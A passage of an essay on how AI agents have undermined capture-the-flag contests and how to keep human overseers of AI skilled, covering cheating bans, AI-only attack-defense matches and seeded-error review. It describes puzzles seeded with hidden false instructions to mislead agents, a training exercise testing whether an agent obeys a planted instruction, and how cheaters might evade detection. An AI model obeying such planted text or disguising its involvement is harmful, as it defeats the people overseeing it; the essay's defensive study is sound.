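| Explaining a solution | Good | Good | Depends on judges | Good | Some | Experts' time |
| Attack-defense with AI | Uneven | Fast | Of team and AI together | Unclear | Good | Servers, staff, large teams |
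| King of the hill with AI | Uneven | Every round | Of team and AI together | Unclear | Good | A new game each time |

### Bans in online contests

kabir.au writes that players ignore AI bans in open online contests and that organizers can hardly enforce them. RITSEC, a student security club at the Rochester Institute of Technology, tried to in 2026. Its players could ask a chatbot to explain a concept but could not show it a puzzle's files. About 800 teams entered, and the organizers disqualified just over 100, according to sylvie, who led the puzzle writing.

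Most of these teams gave themselves away by submitting made-up flags. A model that has the flag format but can't solve the puzzle will often produce a plausible flag that nobody working by hand would arrive at. The organizers also asked teams they suspected to explain their solutions. Players who had solved the puzzle themselves answered eagerly and had opinions about it, while most of the others sent perfectly formatted text that a model had clearly written.

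Of the top 50 teams in CTFtime's world ranking, 36 played at RITSEC, and the organizers disqualified 28 of them. Not everyone on those teams necessarily cheated, since some players had hidden their AI use from their teammates. The organizers reversed only one disqualification after about 20 appeals, but they were judging their own decisions, so the low number of reversals is weak evidence of how often they were wrong. In reviews on CTFtime, some players complained of vague rules and mass bans, and others praised the organizers for trying.

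These methods mostly catch careless players. Someone who reads what her agent did, waits half an hour before submitting the flag and explains the solution in her own words would probably avoid detection. The organizers also examined only the leading teams closely, and sylvie isn't sure the same checks will work even six months later.

Brigham Young University's contest had similar trouble. An organizer's post, *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (2026), explains that the organizers had expected to ban five to seven of the top 25 teams but banned 65 before they had ten clean ones. Some had cheated without AI, for instance by opening a second account to get around a limit on guesses. The organizers often found AI use hard to prove.

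Some organizers think a ban is worth having even without enforcement. LakeCTF, run by students and staff at the Swiss university EPFL, forbids all use of language models, including code completion. The organizers say in *The no-LLM policy* that they won't enforce the rule. They argue that players can also share flags or get outside help undetected, and that the community has always relied on trust. They rejected softer limits, such as allowing only free models, because free models keep improving and a simple rule is easier to follow.

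The comparison with flag sharing is fair, but AI is more tempting because a player needs no accomplice. RITSEC's experience suggests that trusting players fails when a world ranking is at stake. The Danish contest KalmarCTF lowered the stakes by letting teams declare that they used little AI and compete in a separate ranking without prizes. Several players praised this in their CTFtime reviews, and sylvie thinks it could be a model for other events. But such a ranking is of little use to employers, because players would have a reason to lie once employers started hiring from it.

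According to its CTFtime listing, BearcatCTF in Cincinnati let anyone play online, and 362 teams did, but only people who came in person could win prizes.

### Puzzles built to confuse AI

Organizers have also tried to write puzzles that agents can't solve. They have planted text meant to make a model refuse, hidden false instructions in files, and used technology too new for a model's training data. kabir.au reports that current agents mostly ignore the planted text, increasingly notice the false instructions, and look up the new technology on the web. That leaves puzzles that are overcomplicated or depend on guesswork, which people dislike.

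*CTFs and AI* (Apvrille, 2026) lists about 40 countermeasures that organizers have used or considered, and notes a weakness in nearly all of them. Hidden instructions that lead agents to a fake flag work for a couple of months. Apvrille, who helps run the French contest Ph0wn, finds AI better than people at guessing. If so, puzzles that require guessing annoy people without stopping the agents. However, experienced players told Include Security that AI is worse than people at guessing.

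Apvrille, however, disagrees that every such puzzle fails. Ph0wn had good results with puzzles on machines not connected to any other computer, including Minitels, the terminals French households used before the web. Because the machines are isolated, an agent can't run commands on them. A player could still photograph the screen and ask a chatbot what to do next, but she would have to carry out each step herself. Only some kinds of puzzle can work this way.

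sylvie designed several puzzles to expose AI use instead of preventing it. One calculated each character of the flag from a tower of powers, a number far too large for any computer to write out, and kept only the remainder after dividing by 256. The trick is that such remainders repeat. The last digits of the powers of 3, for example, run 3, 9, 7, 1 and then start again. To find the last digit of 3¹⁰⁰², a player divides 1,002 by 4, gets a remainder of 2, and takes the second digit in the cycle, 9.

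A good player might need 20 to 30 minutes to work this out, while a model can do it immediately. The organizers looked more closely at teams that submitted the flag within minutes, but disqualified nobody for speed alone. The puzzle stays enjoyable for people because nothing was added to it to trip up a model, but it stops working as a test once cheaters learn to delay their submissions.

### Playing in the same room

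At LakeCTF's 2026 final, 80 players in ten teams spent eight hours at EPFL working on about 20 puzzles. EPFL (2026) reports that the winners scored 1,843 points, the runners-up 1,829 and the last team 657. By contrast, the top 50 teams in that year's picoCTF all tied. Luca Di Bartolomeo, one of LakeCTF's founders, said the ban let everyone see how teams differed in skill and preparation. Players told EPFL they had enjoyed it.

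The points probably exaggerate those differences. Debono notes that LakeCTF has used a steep scoring curve, which makes a puzzle few teams solve worth far more than one many teams solve. If every team solves 19 puzzles worth 50 points each, and one team also solves a twentieth worth 1,000, that team finishes with 1,950 points and the rest with 950, though they differ by only one puzzle. Debono describes the curve as a way to make one puzzle solved by a person count for more than everything agents can do, and he doubts it will last as models improve.

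Players can break an AI ban even when everyone is in the same room, by getting around a blocked network with a phone's connection or by running a small model on their own laptops. Organizers can lend out laptops without internet access, but Apvrille points out that this is expensive and that players like their own tools. Organizers can also walk around and look at screens, which at least makes cheating risky. If the prize is a job, they will probably need to do both.

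The bigger limitation is the number of places. LakeCTF's final had room for 80 people, while 14,286 played picoCTF. According to kabir.au, most top finals choose their teams through easier qualifying rounds, and fewer of the right people will reach the final if agents solve those rounds. Employers could then see an accurate ranking of a badly chosen group. Beginners get nothing from a final they can't enter, so on-site events can train them only if some are small and local.

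Live solving is stricter still. Players work on the same puzzle while sharing their screens, and the first to finish wins. DEF CON runs an onstage version called LiveCTF, and Debono suggests holding such matches without AI. Beginners may learn more from watching a match than from reading a tidy write-up, because they see the wrong turns as well as the answer. But only a few people can play at a time, the format favors quick workers, and a shared screen doesn't reveal whether a player is also using a second computer. Apvrille adds that hackers don't like giving away all their methods.

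### Two scoreboards in Quebec

HFCTF, the contest at the Hackfest conference in Quebec City, tried separate rankings in person in October 2026. Teams of six entered either an AI or a No-AI contest, which used the same puzzles and lasted 24 hours. *A Look Back on HFCTF 2026 and Where Are We Headed*, by the team lead, dax (2026), reports that twice as many players signed up for the No-AI contest as for the AI one. The No-AI players no longer felt they had to use agents to keep up, and the organizers plan something similar next year.

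The format burdened the volunteers, who had to act as "AI police". They didn't have to question teams often, but some puzzle designers disliked doing it at all. Players also found parts of the rules unclear, especially what counted as giving a puzzle's material to an AI tool. Anyone copying the format would benefit from clarifying this with examples beforehand, since most security tools now include some AI.

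Some AI teams wanted more traps to test their agents, while others were annoyed by the two puzzle sets that included them. dax decided against writing separate puzzles for the AI contest. Doing so would take twice as many designers or twice as much work from each, and dax expects quality would suffer.

The two-to-one preference is a better sign of what players want than a survey, because players had to act on it. But people who had already given up on contests or who think a ban is silly weren't there to choose. Hackfest's *HFCTF 2026* (2026) page advertised more than 60 full teams, or over 360 people, but fewer than 250 came. dax describes attendance as lower than before but gives no reason.

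Ph0wn's players seem more relaxed about AI. About 80% of those who answered its feedback form had nothing against it. That group included 30% who just wanted to win and another 30% who picked a few puzzles to learn from, with or without AI. Apvrille doesn't say how many people answered. The two results are compatible, since a player can be happy to use AI and still prefer a contest where nobody does.

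### Classrooms and explanations

Kearns and colleagues expect meaningful comparison between players to move to classrooms, clubs and camps, where players can see each other working and agree on what help is acceptable. Anyone who cheats there has to face friends, rather than just appearing on an anonymous scoreboard. picoCTF would keep its global ranking as an entry point for newcomers, and teachers could use the same puzzles locally. The university is developing such events under the name Classroom CTF.

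Classroom contests are the cheapest way to restore practice and the company of other students, and many teachers already use picoCTF. They do little to identify the strongest students, because first place in one classroom can't be compared with first place in another. They also depend on teachers who know the subject well enough to tell a student which assumption went wrong and to notice when a student's agent did everything.

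Asking players to explain their solutions would help with both problems. CyLab, the Carnegie Mellon institute behind picoCTF, is working on puzzles where the first plausible answer earns too little unless players also explain their method and its limits. A written explanation alone is weak evidence of a player's skill, because AI can write good ones. Apvrille makes the same objection to short talks, since AI can prepare the slides, but notes that players who rehearse their talks at least learn something.

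Follow-up questions are much harder to prepare for. An examiner could ask a player who has solved the one-byte XOR puzzle what she would do with a three-byte key. The examiner also learns where her understanding stops and can tell her.

Questioning teams takes an expert's time, though. Ten minutes with each of RITSEC's 800 teams would take 133 hours. Questioning only the top 20 would take a little over three, which a small contest could manage before handing out prizes, but the beginners, who need the feedback most, wouldn't get any. Organizers discussed with Apvrille an idea that could spread the work, in which one team solves the first part of a puzzle and explains it to a second team, which has to continue from there. If the explanation is bad, the second team gets stuck, so the organizers don't need to grade it.

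The Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition already asks students to explain what they find. *an uncomprehensive guide to doing well in cptc* describes how teams collect screenshots and record the steps needed to reproduce each problem, while a mock client emails them requests and visits their room with other people. Many findings are small, such as a system that returns people's dates of birth when it shouldn't, and students have to judge them from the company's point of view. An overseer makes much the same judgment when deciding whether a reported flaw is real and serious. AI can draft the report, but it can't easily answer the client in person on a student's behalf.

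### Agents in attack-defense contests

Many people who accept that AI has beaten jeopardy contests want to replace them with attack-defense contests. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argued in December 2025 that attack-defense contests test adaptive reasoning and resilience, which they called "uniquely human, for now". The best-documented matches between AI agents don't show whether this is true, because no people competed in them.

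In *Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* (2025), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran 23 matches on Hack The Box. Each team used Claude Sonnet 4, with one agent attacking the rival's machine and another defending an identical one. A team could earn up to 300 points for stealing flags and 200 for keeping its own services running. In one match, a team gained 100 points for stealing a flag but lost 100 because its services had gone down, and the match ended in a 200–200 draw.

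| What an agent achieved | Times out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the rival's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Repaired a flaw and kept every service running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Did both and kept the rival out | 7 | 15.2% |

When defenders must also keep the services running, repairing no longer looks easier than attacking. Defending agents often changed settings that were fine, such as those for remote login, and broke a working service. Twelve of the 23 matches were draws, and only three of the 11 wins came from stealing flags. People also had to redirect the agents.

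These results are out of date, since Claude Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025. Each match also lasted only 15 minutes, which left little time for a long attack. Agents have since finished ahead of some student teams in the US collegiate defense final and beaten the AI Security Institute's hardest network. 机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026) covers 466 newer matches between agents and cautions that agents' high scores on standard security tests come mostly from working without an opponent. Attack-defense may keep agents from a perfect score for longer than jeopardy does, but there's no good reason to think it will remain a human specialty.

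It also has older faults that AI makes worse. Debono writes that a team needs at least a handful of people to compete, and that preparation often matters more than finding flaws. For instance, a team can record an attack on its own server and automatically launch it at everyone else, and agents make this copying quicker. Staffing can also be expensive. *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (2026) reports that roughly 30 professionals attacked 11 teams at the collegiate final.

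### OtterSec's fund and its shooting game

Debono blames jeopardy's right-or-wrong scoring, which bunches teams together at the top once agents can solve nearly everything. A game scored against rivals has no ceiling, because a better entry can always beat a good one.

OtterSec has committed $100,000 to contests that try this, through its Save CTFs Fund. Organizers send a proposal of about a page with the format, the budget and their plan for dealing with AI. The firm has also become choosier about sponsoring jeopardy contests and wants other sponsors to follow. The fund's sample application is for an online contest with a $5,000 budget and ten games, from shooters to card games, where players write their own software and cheats. The team with the most wins takes the prize.

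Debono tried the idea himself in June 2026 with minions-in-16k, the shooting game in which teams had to work out the server's messages before they could write bots and cheats. He was happy with the ranking, which he thought reflected each team's effort. Teams took different approaches and compared them afterward, and one entrant noticed a weakness in a rival's bot and exploited it by waiting above the bot.

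Debono doesn't yet know how to design such a game for web security, cryptography or attacks on running programs, which make up much of a normal contest. Players also spent effort outguessing their rivals and the rules instead of working on the technical problem. These are Debono's impressions of his own puzzle after one event, and he openly expected players to use AI. Nobody has measured how much the ranking depended on the players rather than their AI.

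Scoring teams against each other always produces a winner. If ten teams ran the same agent with the same instructions, one would still finish first, through luck or because it paid for more computing time. Organizers could test for luck by replaying the games to see whether the ranking holds. They would also have to give every team the same computing budget, because a team that won by spending more could win the replays the same way.

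King of the hill has a further problem when organizers add up points from every round. Suppose each of 100 rounds is worth 10 points. If one team submits a crude bot early and wins the first 60 rounds, and another builds a much better bot and wins the last 40, the team with the crude bot wins 600 to 400. Debono suggests making later rounds worth more or counting only a team's best ones. He has less hope for contests to write the shortest or fastest program, because models are good at improving an answer bit by bit. Apvrille thinks AI is still not so good at this, but expects it may improve.

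HFCTF's players didn't favor new scoring in general, and most preferred the classic format. The king of the hill puzzle occupied one team member for the whole event, and bonus points for the first team to solve a puzzle depended largely on which puzzle a team happened to open first. An organizer who replaces the classic format may get a better measurement but attract fewer players.

### Which score should an employer want?

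Some new contests are meant to measure a person working with AI. At iCTF (2026), run from the University of California, Santa Barbara, players write an agent and send it to the server, where it must solve the challenge by itself. A Hong Kong contest in August 2026 drew 290 teams, and the 40 finalists competed in a simulated attack-defense game with AI agents they had designed, according to 中国网信杂志's *首届“人工智能网络安全挑战赛”决赛在中国香港举行* (2026). Building a good agent is a skill, so these results are useful to employers who need agents built.

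An employer hiring people to oversee AI needs to know which applicants could follow an agent's work closely enough to question it. Suppose an agent working alone solves 18 of 20 puzzles, and two applicants each solve 19 with its help. With the AI switched off, one applicant solves 3 and the other 12. The open contest ranks them equal, so the employer needs their unaided scores to judge which of them could question the agent's work.

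The unaided score isn't sufficient either, since good solvers can be poor at finding other people's mistakes, and an overseer will use AI on the job. The employer should also give both applicants an agent's report that contains errors and see which of its claims they accept. None of the contests described here appears to score this ability directly. Until one does, the best evidence a contest can provide is a result from a supervised event without AI, followed by questions about how the applicant solved a puzzle. A high place in an open online event is much weaker evidence unless the employer also knows what the applicant's agents did.

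### Has any new format improved learning?

No published result appears to show that these contest formats still train people. HFCTF and Ph0wn asked players what they liked. LakeCTF's players said they had fun, and one reported learning a lot, but nobody tested them afterward. Kearns and colleagues say it is still an empirical question whether CyLab's new material works at scale.

HFCTF's two contests can't answer it as they stand, because players chose their own side and the keener learners may have chosen No-AI. Organizers could ask volunteers to let a coin decide which contest they enter over a season, then give everyone the same new puzzles in a supervised room without AI. A common rule of thumb for the number of players needed in each group is:

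```
n = 16 / d²
```

Here d is the difference the organizers hope to detect, in standard deviations. The trials that tested people without AI after they had worked with it found a loss of about 0.42. To detect a difference that large, n is 16 / 0.176, or about 91 players in each group. HFCTF would have had enough people for that in 2026 if most had agreed to the coin toss and come back for the test. Detecting a difference half as large would require about 360 players in each group, so several contests would have to run the trial together.

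## What else could keep people skilled?

Airlines, airports and hospitals have to keep people ready for work that a machine usually does, or for emergencies that rarely happen. Pilots practice flying by hand, baggage screeners search for fake bombs, and young doctors rehearse on simulators before they treat patients. AI evaluators could adapt all of these measures. The evidence for them ranges from good to thin, and nearly all of it comes from jobs that change more slowly than AI oversight.

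### Flying by hand

Autopilots fly airliners for most of each trip, but a pilot has to take over if the autopilot fails. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes advice on keeping pilots ready to do so. Its *SAFO 17007* (2017) asks airlines to teach manual flight as the foundation of a pilot's other technical skills. *Flightpath Management* (2022) encourages pilots to occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and perhaps an entire flight. It leaves the timing to the captain and advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number.

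The EU's regulator, EASA, is more cautious. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) advises airlines to assess carefully when pilots can practice manual flying on commercial flights. Both regulators' documents are non-binding, and European airlines' policies differ widely. Some require full automation except at takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever they can below a certain altitude.

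This advice rests partly on accident reports. A working group that reported to the FAA in 2013 reviewed 26 accidents and found a manual handling error in over 60% of them. The group chose accidents relevant to how crews manage a plane's flight path, so this isn't the rate for accidents in general. Almost everyone the group interviewed mentioned a possible decline in manual skills, but few could provide direct evidence, because airlines seldom collected any.

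### What pilots forget

Thinking skills seem to fade more than physical ones. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still handle the controls and scan their instruments fairly well, even without much recent practice. But when they had to navigate without the flight computer, all but one made a significant error. Most remembered how to operate the older equipment; their worst mistakes came from losing track of where they were and what they had to do next.

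The researchers also switched off the warning system without telling the pilots and made some instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit. All five who didn't compare them strayed from their assigned altitude, and so did seven of the 11 who did. An overseer could fail in the same way, by noticing that an agent's result looks odd but not following up.

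Pilots who said they sometimes practiced with puzzling instrument readings did no better on these failures. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may drill only a few familiar failures, which doesn't prepare pilots for others. The study also had so few pilots that it could have missed a modest benefit.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, found clearer losses in physical skill when 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The two studies are compatible because Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, while Haslbeck and Hoermann scored how far each pilot strayed from the ideal path.

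Gaps in skill have causes other than a lack of recent practice. In *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024) tested 24 pilots, some of whom hadn't flown for up to two years. Those away longest seemed to collect and combine information slightly less often. But half of all the pilots had trouble programming a holding pattern, regardless of how recently they had flown.

### Working with the AI off

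An AI evaluator could set aside regular time for its staff to work without AI. The studies of pilots suggest spending that time on diagnosis and on keeping track of a long investigation, rather than on typing commands. For example, a tester could read an agent's raw record without an AI summary and work out which step first went wrong. Experienced staff may need this practice as much as new staff, if the drop in performance found among Polish colonoscopy doctors was real.

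Working without AI on some days reduces output. Suppose a tester judges 20 reports a day with AI and five without it. Over ten working days, she would judge 200 reports if she always used AI and 185 if she worked without it on one day, a loss of 7.5%. Nobody knows whether one day in ten is enough to keep her skilled. An evaluator could test this by putting staff on different schedules and comparing their skills a year later.

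Staff might also avoid practicing without AI. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of just over 20 airlines. Respondents said pilots worry that flying by hand will make them show up in the airline's data monitoring, and that the less experienced pilots practice least. The survey is small and consists mostly of opinions, but an organization that evaluates AI would create the same worry if it ranked its staff by reports completed. It could exclude days worked without AI from the ranking.

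The comparison with pilots has limits. A pilot can fly an entire approach by hand, in a plane that handles much as it did last year, but an overseer can't repeat everything a team of agents did overnight. Working without AI can preserve her ability to examine part of their work closely, but it won't enable her to judge work that is beyond any person.

### Testing people without it

People are often wrong about how much skill they have kept. In Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic maneuvers without automation and performed below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. Lubold and colleagues found that pilots' accounts of what they had done sometimes differed from what they did, and recommend teaching self-assessment as a skill. An evaluator that asks its staff whether they could still work without AI may therefore be wrongly reassured.

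The content of the test matters. The FAA warns that pilots know many of the required manual exercises so well that the exercises may not reveal their true skill. It also says that checking only the last few miles of a landing mostly tests control of the plane, because the pilot has already done the planning. A standard puzzle with one known flaw would be a similarly narrow test for an overseer. A better test would give her an unfamiliar system and an agent's report on it, and have her judge which claims are true, how serious each flaw is and what the agent failed to examine. Some of the systems should be sound, so that she also has to decide when nothing is wrong.

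Aviation offers a starting point for how often to test. Research from 1971 found that pilots' thinking skills had declined significantly after four months without flying. Casner and colleagues explain that US rules now require pilots to practice at least every six months if they fly on instruments, which takes more thinking than flying by sight. An evaluator could start by testing every six months and adjust the interval once it has results.

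### Fake bombs in real bags

Real bombs almost never appear at airports, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. Threat image projection deals with this by adding fake threats to the real stream of luggage:

1. The X-ray machine scans a passenger's bag.
2. For between 1% and 4% of bags, software adds a stored image of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item.
3. The screener presses a button if she suspects a threat.
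4. The system immediately tells her whether the threat was fake, and records whether she found it.
5. If it was fake, she inspects the bag again without the added image.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores at spotting these with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past them. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher than another's had about 1.5 times the odds of catching a smuggled item. For example, if the lower-scoring screener caught the average of 79%, the higher-scoring one would catch about 85%.

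The scores therefore reflect a real skill, but this doesn't show that the fake threats improved it. Screeners detected more of the fake threats over the four years, perhaps because they got better or because they started to recognize the images. The study also had no comparison group working without fake threats.

Screeners caught a larger share of the fake threats than of the smuggled items, so the fake threats seem to have been easier to find than real ones. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn that artificial-looking images may make the method less effective. Screeners may also start to assume that a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no fake threat. Buser and colleagues therefore argue that airports still need covert tests.

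### Planting errors in AI work

A seeded error is a fault that someone plants in material under review to test and train the reviewer. An evaluator could have a supervisor plant faults in some of an agent's reports, keep a private list of them and mix the reports in with ordinary work. After the reviewer decided, the system would reveal the fault and give her the original report to review, so that no planted fault stayed in the work. OpenAI similarly had contractors insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT for its 2024 research on AI critics.

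The best faults to plant are probably real mistakes by agents, such as submitting a made-up flag or presenting failed runs as a discovery. Supervisors would have to replace the faults regularly, because reviewers will learn to recognize them, as airport screeners may have done.

Suppose a supervisor plants 20 faults and a reviewer finds 14. Her detection rate is 70%, but she may have been lucky or unlucky with those 20. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a range of plausible values for her true rate:

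```
p = 14/20 = 0.70     n = 20     z = 1.96 (for 95%)

middle = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)                    = 0.6678
margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)     = 0.1868
```

The range is 0.6678 ± 0.1868, or about 48% to 85%, so she might miss anywhere from about half of all faults to one in seven. If a colleague finds 17 of the 20, that isn't good evidence that he is better, because someone who finds 70% of faults in the long run would find 17 or more about 11% of the time.

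Planting more faults narrows the range, but it also requires more reports to hide them in. The last column assumes that 2.9% of reports contain a planted fault, the rate the European airport aimed for.

| Faults planted | Faults found | Range for the true rate | Reports to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 48% to 85% | 690 |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% | 3,448 |
| 400 | 280 | 65% to 74% | 13,793 |

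At 20 reports a day, a reviewer would take seven weeks to see 20 planted faults and more than eight months to see 100. Airport screeners check bags much faster than that. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fake threats per screener were enough to compare groups, as long as the images were hard enough. Decisions about one person's job need several times as many. An evaluator could plant faults more often, but the work would then be less like the real job, where faults may be rare.

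Planted faults can also be used to estimate how many real faults remain, as the software engineer Harlan Mills proposed in the early 1970s. If the same reviewer found 35 real faults, and she finds 70% of all faults, there were about 50 real faults and she missed about 15. But if her true rate is anywhere from 48% to 85%, she could have missed as few as 6 or as many as 38. The estimate will also be too low if the planted faults were easier to find than the real ones.

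A detection rate doesn't measure false alarms. A reviewer who rejects every report will find all 20 faults. The evaluator therefore needs to include reports known to be sound and count how many the reviewer rejects.

For now, planted faults are more useful for practice than for ranking staff. Each one gives a reviewer quick feedback, which her job otherwise rarely provides. She can learn from missing a single fault, even though one miss is weak evidence of her overall skill.

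### Simulators and supervised doctors

Medicine has better evidence than aviation or airport security that practice on a substitute improves real work. In 2002 Neal Seymour, Anthony Gallagher and colleagues randomly chose eight of 16 surgical trainees to practice on a virtual-reality simulator until they matched experts' scores. All 16 then operated on patients' gallbladders, with a senior surgeon who didn't know who had used the simulator. The simulator group was 29% faster and made about a sixth as many errors.

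In a 2009 study, Jeffrey Barsuk and colleagues had hospital trainees practice inserting catheters into large veins on a simulator until they met a set standard. Infections from these catheters in one intensive care unit then fell from 3.2 to 0.5 per 1,000 days of use. Other changes in the unit could have contributed, since the researchers didn't assign the training at random.

David Cook and colleagues pooled 609 studies in 2011 and found that simulation greatly improved trainees' knowledge and skill and had a smaller benefit for patients. They compared simulation with no training, so the result doesn't show that simulators are better than other ways to practice.

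The successful programs required trainees to reach a set standard, however long it took. For AI oversight, a trainee might study a recording of an AI agent attacking a mock network and identify every step where the agent broke its instructions. She would repeat the exercise with new recordings until she did as well as an experienced overseer.

Simulators may not work as well for training AI overseers as they do for training surgeons. A surgical instructor knows what a correct operation looks like, and anatomy doesn't change from year to year. Experienced overseers may disagree about whether an AI system is safe, and trainees can't learn the right answer from a simulator if nobody knows it. Simulators are much better suited to practicing how to reproduce attacks and read records than to practicing how to decide whether to release a system.

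Doctors also learn by treating patients under supervision for several years. In 2005 the Dutch educator Olle ten Cate proposed that supervisors decide task by task what a trainee is ready to do alone. An apprentice overseer might start by reproducing flaws others have already confirmed, then judge new reports while a supervisor checks each one, and later work alone on routine cases. She would also draft opinions on whether to release a model, long before anyone relied on them.

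An apprenticeship would also give beginners back work that AI might otherwise take over. AI could reproduce most of the confirmed flaws more cheaply, so an employer would have to assign some of them to the apprentice for practice and accept that the work will take longer.

### Teaching people to audit agents

Contests mostly taught people to break into systems. CyLab is building an AI Security track that starts with basic concepts and should eventually teach students to specify, constrain, test and audit agents, as Kearns and colleagues describe.

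A simple exercise might involve an agent that looks for outdated software on one server. The student specifies the result she wants, a list of programs with their versions and proof that each is out of date. She constrains the agent by letting it read files on that server but not change them or connect to other servers. To test it, she leaves a file on the server containing a false instruction to scan a second one. Finally, she audits the agent's record to see whether it tried to obey that instruction and whether its list matches what is installed. She checks both because the list could be correct even if the agent broke the rules.

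This measure is the closest to the overseer's job but the least tested, since CyLab hasn't finished the track. Some of the details will become outdated quickly as agents change, but checking an agent's claims against evidence it didn't produce should stay useful for longer.

CyLab also plans badges for progress along its courses. Kearns and colleagues argue that a long record of progress through carefully ordered puzzles is better evidence of skill than one contest result. That was a good argument when students had to solve the puzzles themselves, but an agent can now build up the same record. Employers could trust a badge only if it required a supervised test, like those that Kearns and colleagues say medicine, aviation and law already rely on.

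### Why employers may not pay

Employers gain from skilled overseers but have less reason to pay for their training, because a trained person can leave. Suppose a company spends $100,000 training an apprentice, which makes her work worth $60,000 a year more to any employer in the field. If she stays five years for a raise of $30,000 a year, the company gains $150,000, which is $50,000 more than the training cost. If a rival offers her the full $60,000, the company has to match it or lose her, and either way it never recovers the $100,000.

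The economist Gary Becker made this argument in *Human Capital* (1964) and concluded that workers would pay for such training themselves by accepting low wages while they learned. But few beginners can live on very little for years, and AI might take over the job before they finish training.

Employers do pay for some training. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argued in the late 1990s that rivals often can't tell how good a trained worker is, so they don't offer her full value, and her employer keeps part of the gain. If they are right, a public certificate of unaided skill would reward the learner by proving what she can do, but it would also let rivals see how good she is, which would give her employer less reason to train her.

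AI laboratories could get around this by paying into a shared fund. The UK already charges large employers 0.5% of their wage bill above £3 million to fund apprenticeships across the economy. As a rough estimate, suppose 50 new overseers a year each need a three-year apprenticeship costing $150,000 a year. Training 150 apprentices at a time would cost $22.5 million a year, or $3.75 million for each of the six companies that promised the White House they would hire outside auditors. The companies could easily afford this, but they shouldn't choose the apprentices or set the tests, because many of the apprentices will later have to judge the companies' models.

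Insurers could require the companies they cover to have a competent reviewer, much as insurers of private aircraft often require owners to take regular training. This would work only if insurers could tell that skilled review reduces claims, which is hard when they have few past AI disasters to learn from. They would also be more likely to reward skills that companies already have than to pay to train beginners who will qualify years later.

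Governments have the strongest reason to pay to keep experts skilled, because the public suffers if nobody notices a dangerous system. Medicare, the US public health insurance program, has helped fund hospital training for doctors since the 1960s. In cybersecurity, the federal CyberCorps program pays for students' degrees in return for a period of government work. But the program depends on those jobs being available, and in 2025 a federal hiring freeze left some graduates struggling to find the posts their scholarships required.

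### New programs and rules

Recent policies do more to require or encourage skill than to pay for it. The EU's AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these requirements. The Act doesn't require anyone to show what they can do without AI, and its high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and medical devices rather than tests for dangerous hacking ability.

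In April 2025, President Trump ordered a plan for more than a million new US apprentices a year across all trades. AI oversight could qualify, but somebody would have to create the apprenticeships. The White House's auditor pledges add demand for auditors but don't set a standard of skill.

Paid research fellowships may be the closest existing model. Anthropic started one in 2025 that gives people a stipend to work on AI safety for several months under its researchers' guidance. Such programs show that a laboratory will pay to train people whom a rival could hire, perhaps because it can also assess them as potential employees. A few months can help someone who is already capable change fields, but can't turn a beginner into an expert.

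Public AI institutes could offer longer apprenticeships. They see models from several companies, so an apprentice would learn more than one company's methods. The institutes would probably lose many apprentices to better-paid jobs afterward, but this matters less to a government than to a company, because a former apprentice who checks models for an AI lab still serves the public.

### A small corps or a broad base?

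Money for training could go to a small professional corps or to a large number of amateurs. The best argument for a corps is that it can provide every measure described here. A hundred people at $300,000 each would cost $30 million a year, including time to work without AI, planted faults and regular tests. They could see confidential models, which amateurs can't, and employers could recruit them now from people who already have the skills. Aviation similarly relies on a limited number of professionals who train often and have to prove their skills.

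The best argument for keeping a broad base of amateurs is that nobody can reliably pick future experts when they start. For example, picoCTF's organizers probably couldn't have named in advance the few teams that would solve everything in 2019. Amateurs also don't all work for one employer, and they try methods that a small group trained together might never consider. If five amateurs each find half the faults in a system, and their misses are independent, together they will miss only about 3% (0.5⁵), compared with 10% for an expert who finds 90% working alone.

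That calculation depends on the amateurs making unrelated mistakes. If finding a fault takes knowledge that none of them has, all five will miss it. Five people who ask the same AI model for help may also miss the same faults. Amateurs would therefore be most useful for searching widely in public systems, with experts checking what they find. curl's experience with bug bounties shows that this works badly when experts get more reports than they can read.

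For the next few years, the corps should get most of the new money, because companies need overseers sooner than any beginner can qualify. But its members will be hard to replace. A corps of 100 that loses 5% a year needs only five new people annually, but they have to be exceptional, and it can find them only if many more people have been practicing seriously for years. Classroom contests and open archives of old puzzles are a cheap way to keep those people practicing, and corps members could help by spending some of their time teaching them.
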